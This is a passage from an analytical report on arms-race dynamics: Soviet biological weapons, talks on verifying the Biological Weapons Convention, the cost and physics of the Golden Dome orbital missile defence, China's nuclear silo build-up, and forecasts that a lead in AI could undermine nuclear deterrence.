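Western governments gained more access to the other facilities because they were paying to convert them to civilian work. Leitenberg thinks this access gave good assurance that the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites were doing legitimate research. It could not show what the military institutes were doing, or whether they had kept organisms and records from the old programme. Zilinskas presumes the institutes kept both. He and Leitenberg conceded in their joint history that, since nobody outside knows, "perhaps the situation is better than might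 be feared".

Russia's position became harder to believe after Vladimir Putin came to power, when officials went back to denying that an offensive programme had ever existed. In a 2012 article, Putin listed "genetic" weapons among the systems that countries would develop in the more distant future, and his defence minister promised to carry out the tasks in the article. Zilinskas took this as a sign that Russia might start a new programme. The reference to genetic weapons could also have been loose wording in an election-season article, since Putin named several other exotic technologies in the same sentence.

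### The case for a new arms race

Some analysts expect advances in biology and AI to start an arms race. Better technology could make biological weapons cheaper, easier to acquire and more effective, which would attract some governments. Their rivals could not tell whether a new laboratory was meant for medicine or weapons, so they might begin secret work of their own as a precaution. If the first government learned of that work, its fears would seem justified.

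The Soviet programme is the best precedent for this argument, because genetic engineering helped to revive it when it was close to failure. The revival also depended on Ovchinnikov and Smirnov, who promoted the technology in a political system where hardly anyone could question them. AI could give today's weapons scientists a similar case for funding.

### Cross and Carus's reply

Cross and Carus think a biological arms race is highly unlikely. Few of the roughly two dozen programmes they count since 1900 still exist, and the number active at any one time has fallen since the late 1970s. The table adds American assessments, including an earlier one reported by the Arms Control Association.

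| Period | States | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Between the world wars | 7 | Cross and Carus |
| Late 1970s | 10 | Cross and Carus |
| 2002 and 2003 | 6 (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria) | US government |
| April 2025 | 2 (Russia and North Korea), with concerns about Iran and China | US government |

These figures are not strictly comparable because the American government has changed its wording and probably its standards of evidence. Even so, counting both Iran and China would bring the present total to only four.

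They also argue that fear of a rival was seldom clearly the main motive. Officials and scientists often had their own reasons, and leaders were not always in control. In Nazi Germany, for example, the SS worked on offensive biological weapons even though Hitler had forbidden it. Most programmes since the Second World War have belonged to security services interested in assassination, and such programmes give other countries little reason to build an arsenal.

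Past arms races also involved weapons that rivals could see and count, such as battleships and missiles. States with large biological programmes have usually relied on factories that could start production when needed, instead of keeping big stockpiles, so a government cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind. Cross and Carus give this as one reason the usual theories of arms races do not apply. But the uncertainty could also make a frightened government keep expanding its programme, since it would never know when it had done enough.

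The falling count is the strongest part of Cross and Carus's case, but it relies on the kind of intelligence that missed most of the Soviet effort. They themselves write that spies are largely unable to detect small secret programmes, while large ones are more likely to be exposed by their special units, training and exercises. The evidence that large programmes have become rare is therefore stronger than the evidence that small ones have. The count is also a better guide to the risk of a race among many states than to the risk that a single government will expand in secret, as the Soviet Union did.

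### Current assessments and accusations

The US State Department (2025) reports annually on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. In the April 2025 report, as Cross and Carus summarise it, the department judged that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, that Iran still intends to research and develop such weapons, and that some Chinese activities raise concerns about compliance. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the concerns about China include military research on organisms and toxins, which the department said was using AI.

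These are the judgements of one government, which is a rival of all four countries. The public report devotes only a page or two to each country, so outsiders have little to check. Russia denies having had an offensive programme, even in Soviet times. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that China has always supported a complete ban on weapons of mass destruction.

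Russia in turn accuses the United States of running secret weapons laboratories in countries near its borders. *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021), from CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre, explains that most of these sites had belonged to the Soviet programme and that American money helped turn them into public health laboratories. The paper also found that some of the officers who revived such accusations from 1998 onwards had run Russia's own offensive programmes.

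If Russian leaders sincerely misread these laboratories, this would be an example of the security dilemma, because a project to dismantle weapons facilities would have looked like preparation for an attack. CISSM, however, thinks there is little doubt that the Russian government knows the accusations are false. Cross and Carus have found no evidence that the campaign has led any country to start a biological weapons programme.

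### Talks on strengthening the convention

The convention has 189 member states. In 2022 they set up a working group to recommend improvements, and verification is one of its seven subjects. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the group made progress on plans for a body to review new science and technology, including how often the body should report. Members remained deeply divided over export controls. Some want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales that could help a weapons programme.

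The group had only five days of negotiation left after that session. On 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told its members that AI and biotechnology were making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain, and that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

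The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) starts from the premise that verification cannot provide certainty. It recommends combining remote monitoring with limited visits, and grading each country's compliance on a scale instead of declaring it innocent or guilty. Countries could appeal against their grades. A scale would suit the ambiguous evidence that biology usually produces, although a state with a well-hidden programme might receive a good grade and use it as cover.

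The group is due to report to a review conference in 2027. Members decide by consensus, so any verification system would need the agreement of Russia, which has kept its military institutes closed for more than 30 years, and of the United States, which rejected the last attempt to create one.

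## Missile defence in space and the Chinese and Russian responses

Missile defence is much harder to hide than a biological weapons programme, since the United States announces its tests and Congress debates the budget. China and Russia can follow the tests and debates and still not know how the United States would use the system. Interceptors that could protect American cities from North Korea could also protect them from the few missiles China or Russia had left after an American first strike.

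### How a weak defence could help a first strike

Even a defence that stops a fixed share of missiles makes a first strike more effective. Real defences can also engage only a limited number of missiles at once, so a larger share gets through in a full attack than in a weakened one. Suppose a system can engage ten missiles at a time and has an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping each.

| Missiles launched together | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
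|---|---|---|
| 300 | 292 | None |
| 25 | 17 | None |
| 10 | 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 51% |

The system would also have spare interceptors against only three missiles. If it could fire three interceptors at each missile, and their failures were independent, its chance of stopping all three missiles would rise to about 98 per cent. A first strike would probably damage the victim's communications too, so surviving crews might fire at different times, and the defence would then have only a few missiles to intercept at once.

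An attacker would be unwise to rely on these odds, because interceptors of one design share faults and no country has used such a system against a real nuclear attack. The victim's planners have to worry that the defence might work better than they expect, because they would learn this only when it was too late to build more missiles.

### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

President Trump ordered the system now called Golden Dome in January 2025. His order called for interceptors in orbit and a defence against missile attacks by any enemy, including Russia and China. The Pentagon has since set narrower goals for the first few years. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described two stages in September 2026. By 2028 the Pentagon would link existing equipment to defend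 against smaller states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on American leaders. By 2035 it would add newer technology, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

Estimates of Golden Dome's cost differ by a factor of about 20, mainly because they describe different systems. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) traces the official figures. The American Institute of Physics reports the highest estimate, by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute.

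| Who made the estimate | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, May 2025 | $175 billion | A complete system in three years |
| Guetlein, March 2026 | $185 billion | Ten years of the Pentagon's plan |
| Congressional Budget Office, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | 20 years of a system that meets the executive order |
| Harrison, September 2025 | $3.6 trillion | Nearly perfect defence against every kind of threat from the air |

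The Pentagon refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) on its design, so the CBO worked from the executive order and called the result "one illustrative approach", according to PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

The CBO's version of Golden Dome has 7,800 interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that they account for more than 60 per cent of the total cost but could engage only ten missiles at once. That is over $70 billion per missile. The CBO also included about half a dozen ground sites for stopping intercontinental missiles and 35 regional sites for stopping cruise and hypersonic missiles. It still concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the system, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The cost-exchange ratio strongly favours the attacker, because an eleventh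 missile costs a tiny fraction of $70 billion. Only a very large fall in interceptor prices, which some forecasters expect from AI, could change this.

Congress gave missile defence about $24 billion in July 2025, including $5.6 billion for interceptors in orbit. It used reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. By August 2026 Golden Dome had committed 90 per cent of the money, and Guetlein warned that progress could stall without more (Defense One, 2026). The White House had asked for another $17.5 billion for 2027, but most of it depended on a second reconciliation bill (Federal News Network, *White House seeks $17.5 billion for Golden Dome*, 2026). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated in September that this money was unlikely to come.

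In November Senate appropriators cut the request sharply in a draft bill. The Republican-led committee thought reliance on reconciliation threatened the programme's success, according to Lawrence's *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026). Golden Dome's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the same week that work was continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). The programme can therefore continue for a while, but the 2035 stage will need money that Congress has not yet approved.

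So far the Pentagon has mostly tested the links between Golden Dome's parts. *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the first large tests checked command software and the connections that carry data from sensors to weapons. A new ground-based interceptor from Lockheed Martin had passed two tests by August 2026, though motor problems had delayed it by 18 months (Novelly, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, 2026).

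The constellation of orbiting interceptors does not yet exist (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). The Space Force is running a four-stage contest to develop it, with $3.2 billion in prizes. Twelve companies passed the first stage in 2026 with tests on the ground. From 2027 they must fly an interceptor to a chosen point in space, and each team that succeeds will earn $126 million. In later stages they must show that the weapon works in space and can operate with the rest of Golden Dome. An official quoted in *Air & Space Forces Magazine* said the Space Force would decide on production only after the contest had shown that the interceptors were effective and affordable.

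Supporters of space-based missile defence are counting on cheap commercial technology to make it possible. A draft bill in the U.S. Senate (2025) cites lower costs and commercial advances as reasons to deploy sensors and interceptors in orbit quickly. SpaceX was about to receive $2 billion for satellites that track missiles and aircraft, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by AIP. Defence officials also plan to use AI in the system, according to GovConWire (2026), but have released few technical details.

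### Why most interceptors in orbit are out of place

The best time to stop a missile is the boost phase, the first few minutes, while its engines are burning. The flame is easy to see, and the missile has not yet released its warheads or decoys. Later, in the vacuum of space, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, describes telling them apart as a problem that decades of work have not solved.

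An interceptor has very little time to hit a missile during its boost phase. A modern solid-fuel missile burns for about three minutes. Satellites need about 30 seconds to detect it and another 15 to estimate its course. If commanders then take 30 seconds to decide, and the interceptor has to hit five seconds before the engines stop, it has 100 seconds to reach the missile.

An interceptor therefore has to be close by when the missile takes off, but a satellite in low orbit cannot stay above a missile field. At an altitude of 300 km it moves at about 7.7 km a second and circles the Earth every 90 minutes. If its interceptor can reach 150 km in any direction, a silo is within range for at most about 40 seconds on each pass. The Earth also turns beneath the orbit, so most orbits do not bring the silo within range. Keeping one interceptor within range at all times takes thousands of them, because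 nearly all are out of range at any given moment.

Wright, a researcher at MIT, analysed Brilliant Swarms, a system that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton proposed in March 2025. Booz Allen described up to 2,000 satellites, each weighing 40 to 80 kg, at a cost of $25 billion. Wright found that the part that steers into the missile would weigh about 95 kg with fuel, not counting the rocket that carries it there. He therefore also examined satellites weighing 240 kg or more, at least three times Booz Allen's upper limit. The figures below assume that the system fires as soon as it has a target, with no time for a decision.

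| Number and arrangement | Weight of each satellite | Share of mid-latitude sky covered | Missiles it could engage from one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 in groups of five | 240 kg | Under 5% | Up to five, where there is coverage |
| 2,000 spaced singly | 240 kg | 23% | One, where there is coverage |
| 14,000 spaced singly | 240 kg | All | Usually one |
| 2,000 spaced singly | 855 kg | All | Usually one |
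| 10,000 in groups of five | 855 kg | All | At least five |

A bigger rocket extends an interceptor's reach by making it faster, but the rocket's weight rises steeply with speed. If commanders take 30 seconds to decide, each satellite has to weigh 2,490 kg instead of 855 kg to cover the same area in the time left.

Wright argues that partial coverage amounts to no coverage in practice, because satellites follow predictable paths and a country can launch its missiles when none is in range. The argument is most convincing for a country that can choose when to launch. A country that had just suffered a first strike might have lost the equipment it uses to track the satellites, and its crews might not be able to wait for a gap. It could calculate the gaps in advance, but the results would be reliable only if the satellites kept to their orbits.

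Booz Allen suggested that AI-assisted tracking would let interceptors fire very early. Faster decisions would help somewhat. By Wright's figures, removing the 30 seconds of decision time extends the reach of a 240 kg satellite's interceptor from 100 to 150 km, which more than doubles the area it covers. However, 45 seconds after launch there is little indication of where the missile is going. An interceptor fired that early needs extra fuel to correct its course and may be wasted on a rocket that was never a threat.

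Brilliant Swarms would also cost far more than $25 billion over time, because its satellites last only four or five years. Wright puts the 20-year cost at $85 billion to $105 billion, even using Booz Allen's weights. Rivals could respond by building missiles that burn faster. American studies concluded decades ago that a long-range missile could finish its boost phase in under a minute, which would leave an interceptor almost no time to reach it.

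Wright analysed one company's early proposal, and the designs in the Space Force contest are mostly secret. Better engineering could reduce the weights he calculated, but it would not lengthen the boost phase or keep a satellite in low orbit over one spot. Every design will therefore need many interceptors for each missile it can engage.

### The supporters' case

Supporters see the shield as only one part of deterrence. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard in April that several layers of defence would complicate an enemy's planning and give the United States more chances to intercept each missile. An enemy that could no longer count on one or two missiles getting through would have to fire many, and so risk a much larger reply. This would make small attacks less useful for coercion. The system would also save lives if deterrence failed.

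Critics reply that Golden Dome would not provide enough protection. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense told Federal News Network that even one nuclear missile getting through would be catastrophic, and that in a nuclear war many probably would get through. This is a strong argument against relying on Golden Dome in an all-out war with Russia, but a weaker one against using it to stop a single missile from North Korea.

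Protecting American leaders from a surprise attack is the programme's most defensible aim. A president who survives can order retaliation, which strengthens the American second strike without in itself weakening anyone else's. But an attack on a few command posts could be about as small as the retaliation from a country that had lost most of its missiles. A system that could stop the surprise attack might therefore also stop the retaliation, and a rival could not tell which use the United States intended.

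The United States could make its intentions clearer through its placement of interceptors, because short-range ones around silos and command posts would not protect cities. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports that Admiral Correll of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said his command was deciding which places Golden Dome should protect first. Interceptors in orbit cannot provide the same reassurance, because they engage missiles soon after launch, wherever the missiles are headed.

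### Weapons that evade the defence

Russia could overwhelm Golden Dome through numbers alone. Correll put its forces at 2,600 strategic warheads and up to 2,000 more for regional use. Russia has nevertheless developed several weapons to avoid missile defences. President Putin described some of them in a 2018 speech. Wright and Fetter (2026) note in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* that he presented them as answers to the defences the United States began building after it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. They include a very fast manoeuvring glider called Avangard, a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik. Putin also showed an animation of a large new missile, Sarmat, reaching the United States over the South Pole.

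An older Soviet weapon, the fractional orbital bombardment system, could also take the southern route. It put a warhead into orbit and brought it down before it had completed a full circle. In the 1960s the United States was building radars that faced north, the direction from which ordinary Soviet missiles would come. The Soviet Union put the orbital system into service in 1968, and a year later the United States had a south-facing radar working in Florida. The 1972 treaty then limited both sides' missile defences, which removed the main reason for the weapon. An unratified 1979 treaty would have banned it, and the Soviet Union began dismantling it in 1982.

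China revived interest in orbital weapons in 2021, when it sent an object into orbit that reportedly circled the Earth and released a glider. Wright and Fetter concluded that such weapons are not "a game-changing advance in technology or capability". A warhead in a very low orbit could pass beneath current US long-range interceptors. But reaching orbit takes more energy, and the warhead needs an extra rocket to bring it down, so a missile could carry only a third to a half of the warhead weight it could carry on an ordinary path.

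The orbital route is worthwhile only if the defence is good enough. Suppose a country can deliver 90 warheads by ordinary missile or 30 by the orbital route, and all 30 would get through. The orbital route is better only if the defence would stop more than 60 of the 90. Wright and Fetter doubt that current American defences are that effective against a country that uses decoys, although China and Russia may want insurance against better ones.

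These weapons could either stabilise or destabilise a nuclear balance. If they convince a government that its retaliation would get through, it has less reason to build more missiles. But they also shorten the warning of an attack. Wright and Fetter estimate that American leaders might have about 10 minutes to respond instead of 20. They think this is still enough time to order retaliation, so an attacker could not count on preventing it. But leaders who expected less warning might plan to decide faster, which would increase the danger from false alarms. An attack with only a few minutes' warning would be more worrying, and Wright and Fetter urge the United States to make sure that such an attack could not succeed.

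### China's new silos

China has also increased the number of missiles and warheads that a defence would have to stop. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. The table compares this estimate with the Pentagon's figures.

| Year | Chinese warheads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | Pentagon |
| 2022 | Over 400 | Pentagon |
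| 2024 | Over 600 | Pentagon |
| 2026 | About 620 | Kristensen and colleagues |
| 2030 | Over 1,000 (forecast) | Pentagon |

The Pentagon acknowledged in 2025 that production had slowed, but it kept its forecast for 2030. Earlier American forecasts were not always reliable. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994.

The most visible part of the build-up is the 320 silos that China began building in its northern deserts in 2020. There are 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 near Yulin. China is also building about 30 silos for older liquid-fuel missiles further south. In testimony to a House subcommittee in April, Gebara (2026) repeated the Pentagon's assessment that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the northern silos.

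Commercial satellite images have not confirmed this. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading, although crews could have loaded missiles between pictures. They could reach a total above 600 warheads only by assigning as many as 160 to the new silos. Any missiles in the silos may not have been ready to launch. American intelligence reported in 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly, and later images showed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably for repairs. China is thought to store nearly all its warheads away from their missiles, so a loaded silo may not be able to fire a nuclear weapon at short notice.

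### How many Chinese missiles would survive

For decades, China relied on a nuclear force that might well not have survived an attack. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange and applied it to a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. He concluded that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in every period he examined. China still felt able to deter both countries, which suggests to Wu that it set a very low standard for deterrence.

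Wu had earlier called the idea behind this "first strike uncertainty" in *Certainty of Uncertainty*. China could deter an attacker that was unsure of destroying all its missiles, even if China itself was unsure they would survive. A summary of his research in the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty* adds that China put political control of its weapons ahead of their survival. Keeping warheads apart from missiles makes an unauthorised launch harder, but it also slows retaliation. Better American surveillance and missile defences make China's deterrent less reliable because they reduce the attacker's uncertainty.

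CSIS used a model based on Wu's to estimate what would be left of China's force after an American strike in 2025 and in 2035.

| Chinese force | What survives |
|---|---|
| Silos, 2025 | Probably nothing |
| Silos, 2035, with all the new fields loaded | Two or three missiles at most |
| Mobile launchers on normal alert | Very few |
| Mobile launchers on high alert, 2030s | At most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads |

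The silo estimates assume that the United States uses accurate submarine-launched warheads and that China does not fire before they land. For 2035, CSIS assumes that half the missiles carry warheads in peacetime. The estimates for mobile missiles assume that China moves its launchers to underground sites in a crisis and that every planned unit has all its launchers. CSIS took the chances of detecting the launchers from Wu's study and assumed that American surveillance would keep improving. It excluded some warheads from the count because Chinese planners would expect some to fail.

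Detection is the weakest of these assumptions. Wu's published cases end in 2010, so the estimates for the 2030s depend on how well future satellites can see through future disguises. If Chinese crews adopt the cheap countermeasures that MacDonald recommended, many more launchers could survive. CSIS may also be wrong to expect that American forces will confine Chinese submarines to waters from which their missiles cannot reach most of the United States.

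At two warheads per silo, the strike would also use 700 American warheads on 350 silos. Under New START's old limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, an American president who kept half in reserve against Russia would have had only 75 left for the mobile launchers. CSIS therefore thinks it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit its advantage. Silos can be useful even if nearly all of them would be destroyed, because the attacker has to use warheads on each one.

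Kristensen and colleagues are more confident than CSIS that China could retaliate, because they think no attacker could destroy every launcher hidden in tunnels across China's mountains. CSIS also expects some launchers to survive a strike on an alerted force, but the two assessments differ over whether that is enough, which depends partly on Golden Dome. Thirty warheads could devastate American cities, but CSIS notes that advocates of better national missile defences consider an attack of this size "limited". If 22 launchers and three silos each fired one missile at the same time, the orbiting interceptors described by the CBO could engage ten of the 25, leaving the rest to interceptors on the ground.

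Launch on warning would change these estimates. If China fired 100 loaded silo missiles before the American warheads arrived, the defence would face all 100 from the silos instead of two or three. The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards launch on warning and had probably put five early-warning satellites into orbit by early 2025. Chinese missile units have also practised it. In a 2021 exercise, a commander who learned that an enemy missile would hit in five minutes ordered his troops to launch on the spot instead of evacuating. Kristensen and colleagues do not regard this as proof of a new policy, because China could also want the option of firing quickly once an attack had begun.

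### Explaining the build-up

Work on the silos began almost five years before Trump's order, so Golden Dome cannot have caused China to start building them, but earlier American forces could have. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that American weapons and defences might push China to expand its arsenal or adopt launch on warning. China has since expanded its arsenal and may be adopting launch on warning. Because this prediction was made five years in advance, it is better evidence for the security dilemma than an explanation analysts devised after seeing the silos.

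Successive American governments gave China further reason to worry by declining to say whether they accepted that China could retaliate against the United States. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts who thought that "something must be seriously wrong in the relationship" if Washington could not answer so simple a question. The United States may have wanted to limit the damage from a Chinese attack without planning to strike first, but it would need much the same forces for either purpose.

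The effect on Washington also fits the theory. In *China and Nuclear Weapons*, Talmadge (2019) judged that China's improvements were largely meant to help its forces survive but were causing anxiety in the United States anyway. The Pentagon is now reviewing how many strategic weapons the United States needs.

China's nuclear build-up has at least four other possible explanations. China may want the prestige of a large arsenal, or to use nuclear threats to coerce its neighbours and keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Its missile force and arms industry may have promoted the build-up for their own benefit, much as Soviet scientists promoted biological weapons. Or China may aim to match or surpass the United States. China would behave somewhat differently under each explanation.

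| Explanation | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Better warning, hiding and dispersal; growth that slows once retaliation is secure | New warning satellites and drills in surviving attack, but also silos that are easy to find |
| Prestige | Publicity for the size of the arsenal, with less concern for whether it would survive | Military parades, but China has barely acknowledged the silos |
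| Coercion | Smaller weapons for regional use; nuclear threats in disputes; a weaker promise not to use nuclear weapons first | The Pentagon thinks China is probably seeking low-yield weapons; the promise stands |
| Bureaucratic interests | Building that continues when it serves no clear military purpose | Corruption and faulty silos, but leaders also purged the missile force |
| Superiority | Enough accurate warheads to threaten American forces; much more plutonium production | No sign of parity; new reactors could supply plutonium |

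The case for superiority is the weakest. The Pentagon has stopped repeating its forecast that China would have 1,500 warheads in 2035, and even that number would be less than half the present American stockpile. Kristensen and colleagues judge that China's existing nuclear material could support about 1,000 warheads, so a much larger arsenal would require producing more material. China insists that its new reactors are for civilian power. If it used them to make large amounts of plutonium for weapons, this case would be much stronger.

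It is hard to tell whether China's nuclear build-up is meant for survival or coercion, because a force that can survive an American attack also makes it riskier for the United States to intervene in Asia. Defense Priorities argues that China wants to avoid being coerced, especially over Taiwan. Gebara told Congress that the build-up would give Chinese leaders new options for coercing others. Both could be right. If the Chinese government no longer feared an American first strike, it might be calmer in a crisis, or it might take more risks with conventional forces.

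The need to survive a first strike explains the timing of China's build-up and much of its design, but not everything about it. Low-yield weapons for regional use would do little to help the force survive. Corruption and rivalry within the missile force may help explain why China built so many silos so quickly when quieter submarines would have been harder to destroy. CSIS also thinks several motives, some of them conflicting, have shaped Chinese policy.

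The clearest test of whether fear of a first strike explains China's expansion would be how China responded if the United States accepted firm limits on interceptors. The explanation would look much stronger if the expansion then slowed, as Soviet interest in orbital weapons faded after the 1972 treaty, and weak if it continued. Golden Dome is a less useful test because it expands American defences, and more Chinese missiles in the 2030s could be either a response to the interceptors or the continuation of an existing plan.

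## Forecasts that a large lead in AI could end mutual deterrence

Forecasters who think a missile shield could become affordable expect AI to do much of the engineering. They see AI more as a faster and cheaper way to invent and build weapons than as a weapon itself. Pruet and colleagues compare it to the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough for sailors to work out their longitude. Its makers wanted to help commercial shipping, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

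If AI has a similar effect, one country could acquire much better satellites, interceptors and underwater drones within a few years. Its rivals' missiles and submarines would still work but might no longer survive a first strike.

### Pimpale's six requirements for a disarming strike

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things an attacker would have to achieve together. Pimpale thinks AI-assisted research could help with all of them.

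| What the attacker must do | What Pimpale thinks could help |
|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Missiles that arrive sooner; cyber operations that delay or confuse the response |
| Destroy the submarines | Radar and laser satellites; underwater drones |
| Destroy the mobile launchers | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy the silos | Faster and more accurate missiles |
| Stop the missiles that survive | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit |
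| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Accurate, low-yield weapons that would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions |

The nuclear taboo is the moral revulsion that may have helped to keep leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945.

Pimpale argues that expense, not physics, has kept countries from meeting these requirements. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then pursue several enormous projects at once while its rivals were still paying the old prices.

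Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* gives a longer version of the argument and describes how the attack might go. Only the United States and China could attempt it. It would be easiest in peacetime and without warning, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. The attacker would have to find the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the victim's leaders could order a response. Missile defence would intercept whatever the victim could still launch, using thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

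This plan depends on surprise, but nobody could put 100,000 interceptors into orbit unnoticed. A rival that saw them go up could send more submarines to sea and move its launchers out of their garrisons, removing the conditions that make a peacetime strike easiest. Pimpale recognises that an open build-up gives the rival time to respond, but argues that the country with better AI would find answers to each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent new ones. That is plausible for software and electronics, but much less so for tunnels and decoys, which he concedes defenders can build fairly quickly.

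### Reversing the cost-exchange ratio

Suppose a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A country that relies on interceptors must then spend $10 for every dollar its enemy spends on missiles, which it cannot keep up for long. In Pimpale's example, AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, so the defender spends 10 cents for every dollar the enemy spends.

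The prices are only illustrative, but the size of the fall matters. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is hundredfold, whereas Pimpale forecasts a fall of about tenfold for the mid-2030s (though his longer paper mentions "orders of magnitude"). A tenfold fall would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile, and neither side would have an advantage.

The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough for each missile. But the Congressional Budget Office's version of Golden Dome has 780 orbital interceptors for each missile it can engage at once.

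| Price of one interceptor | Cost of stopping $1 of missiles with one interceptor each | Cost with 780 interceptors each |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 | $7,800 |
| $1 million | $1 | $780 |
| $100,000 | 10 cents | $78 |

Even after a hundredfold fall in price, the orbital defence would cost far more than the missiles. A first strike helps the attacker because missiles destroyed on the ground don't have to be intercepted. If the strike destroys 90 per cent of any missiles the victim adds, the victim has to buy ten, for $10 million, for one to survive. Intercepting that missile from orbit would still cost $78 million. If the strike destroys 99 per cent, each additional surviving missile costs the victim $100 million, and the defence becomes cheaper than the missiles, at least before counting the cost of the attacker's own warheads. Cheap interceptors would therefore be most useful to a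 country that could already destroy nearly all of its rival's missiles.

Present prices are far from those in the example. The Congressional Budget Office's figures imply a cost of more than $90 million over 20 years for each place in the orbital network. A tenfold reduction would bring that to about $9 million.

### How far AI could cut costs

Pimpale supports his forecast with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

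| Type of spending | Share of the total | How much is desk work, in Pimpale's view |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28 to 48% | Most of it; the rest pays for propellant, test sites and hardware |
| Administration, sales and legal work | 21 to 22% | Almost all |
| Making and launching the products | 31 to 51% | Some; the rest is technicians' labour, materials and parts |

If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For total costs to fall tenfold, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

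Pimpale gives some evidence that AI could make defence products much cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over a small number of units. Defence companies also spend heavily on paperwork and on staff with security clearances, and he expects AI to replace much of both. A tenfold reduction in cost therefore seems possible for some products, but a hundredfold reduction would require materials and factory labour to become almost free.

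The accounts come from companies that make few of each product, so research is a large part of their prices. Mass production spreads that cost over more units, with or without AI. Suppose an interceptor takes $5 billion to develop and $1 million to build. If a country buys 500, each costs $11 million, and free research would save $10 million. If it buys 50,000, each costs $1.1 million, and free research would save only $100,000. Pimpale's orbital network would be a similarly large order, so its price would depend mostly on manufacturing and launch. Launching a 240 kg satellite, the lightest that Wright thought workable, would have to cost less than about $420 a kilogram to keep the total under $100,000, even if the satellite itself were free.

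Testing and construction also limit how quickly a lead in AI could produce weapons. Pimpale acknowledges that even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments. This follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If a ten-year weapons programme consists of six years of desk work and four of testing and building, doing the desk work ten times faster cuts the total to 4.6 years, which makes the whole programme only about twice as fast. Simulations could replace some tests, but a government planning to rely on an interceptor to protect its cities would want to see it work in real ones.

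The desk work is changing faster than Pimpale assumed. He expected models in the early 2030s to complete software tasks lasting several days, but by late 2026 they often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic estimated in September that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Most of that research happens on computers, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly AI could take over work on rocket motors or sonar.

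Armed forces may also be slow to use what AI produces. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well institutions absorb it, and suggested that they can absorb little of what it offers.

Pimpale's forecast depends on the United States extending its lead in AI over China, which he puts at about seven months. He thinks it would take two to five years to turn a sufficient lead into the ability to disarm a rival. If the gap stayed at seven months, China would have the same design tools long before the United States had finished building. He thinks the lead might grow because better AI speeds up AI research and because laboratories may learn to keep secrets.

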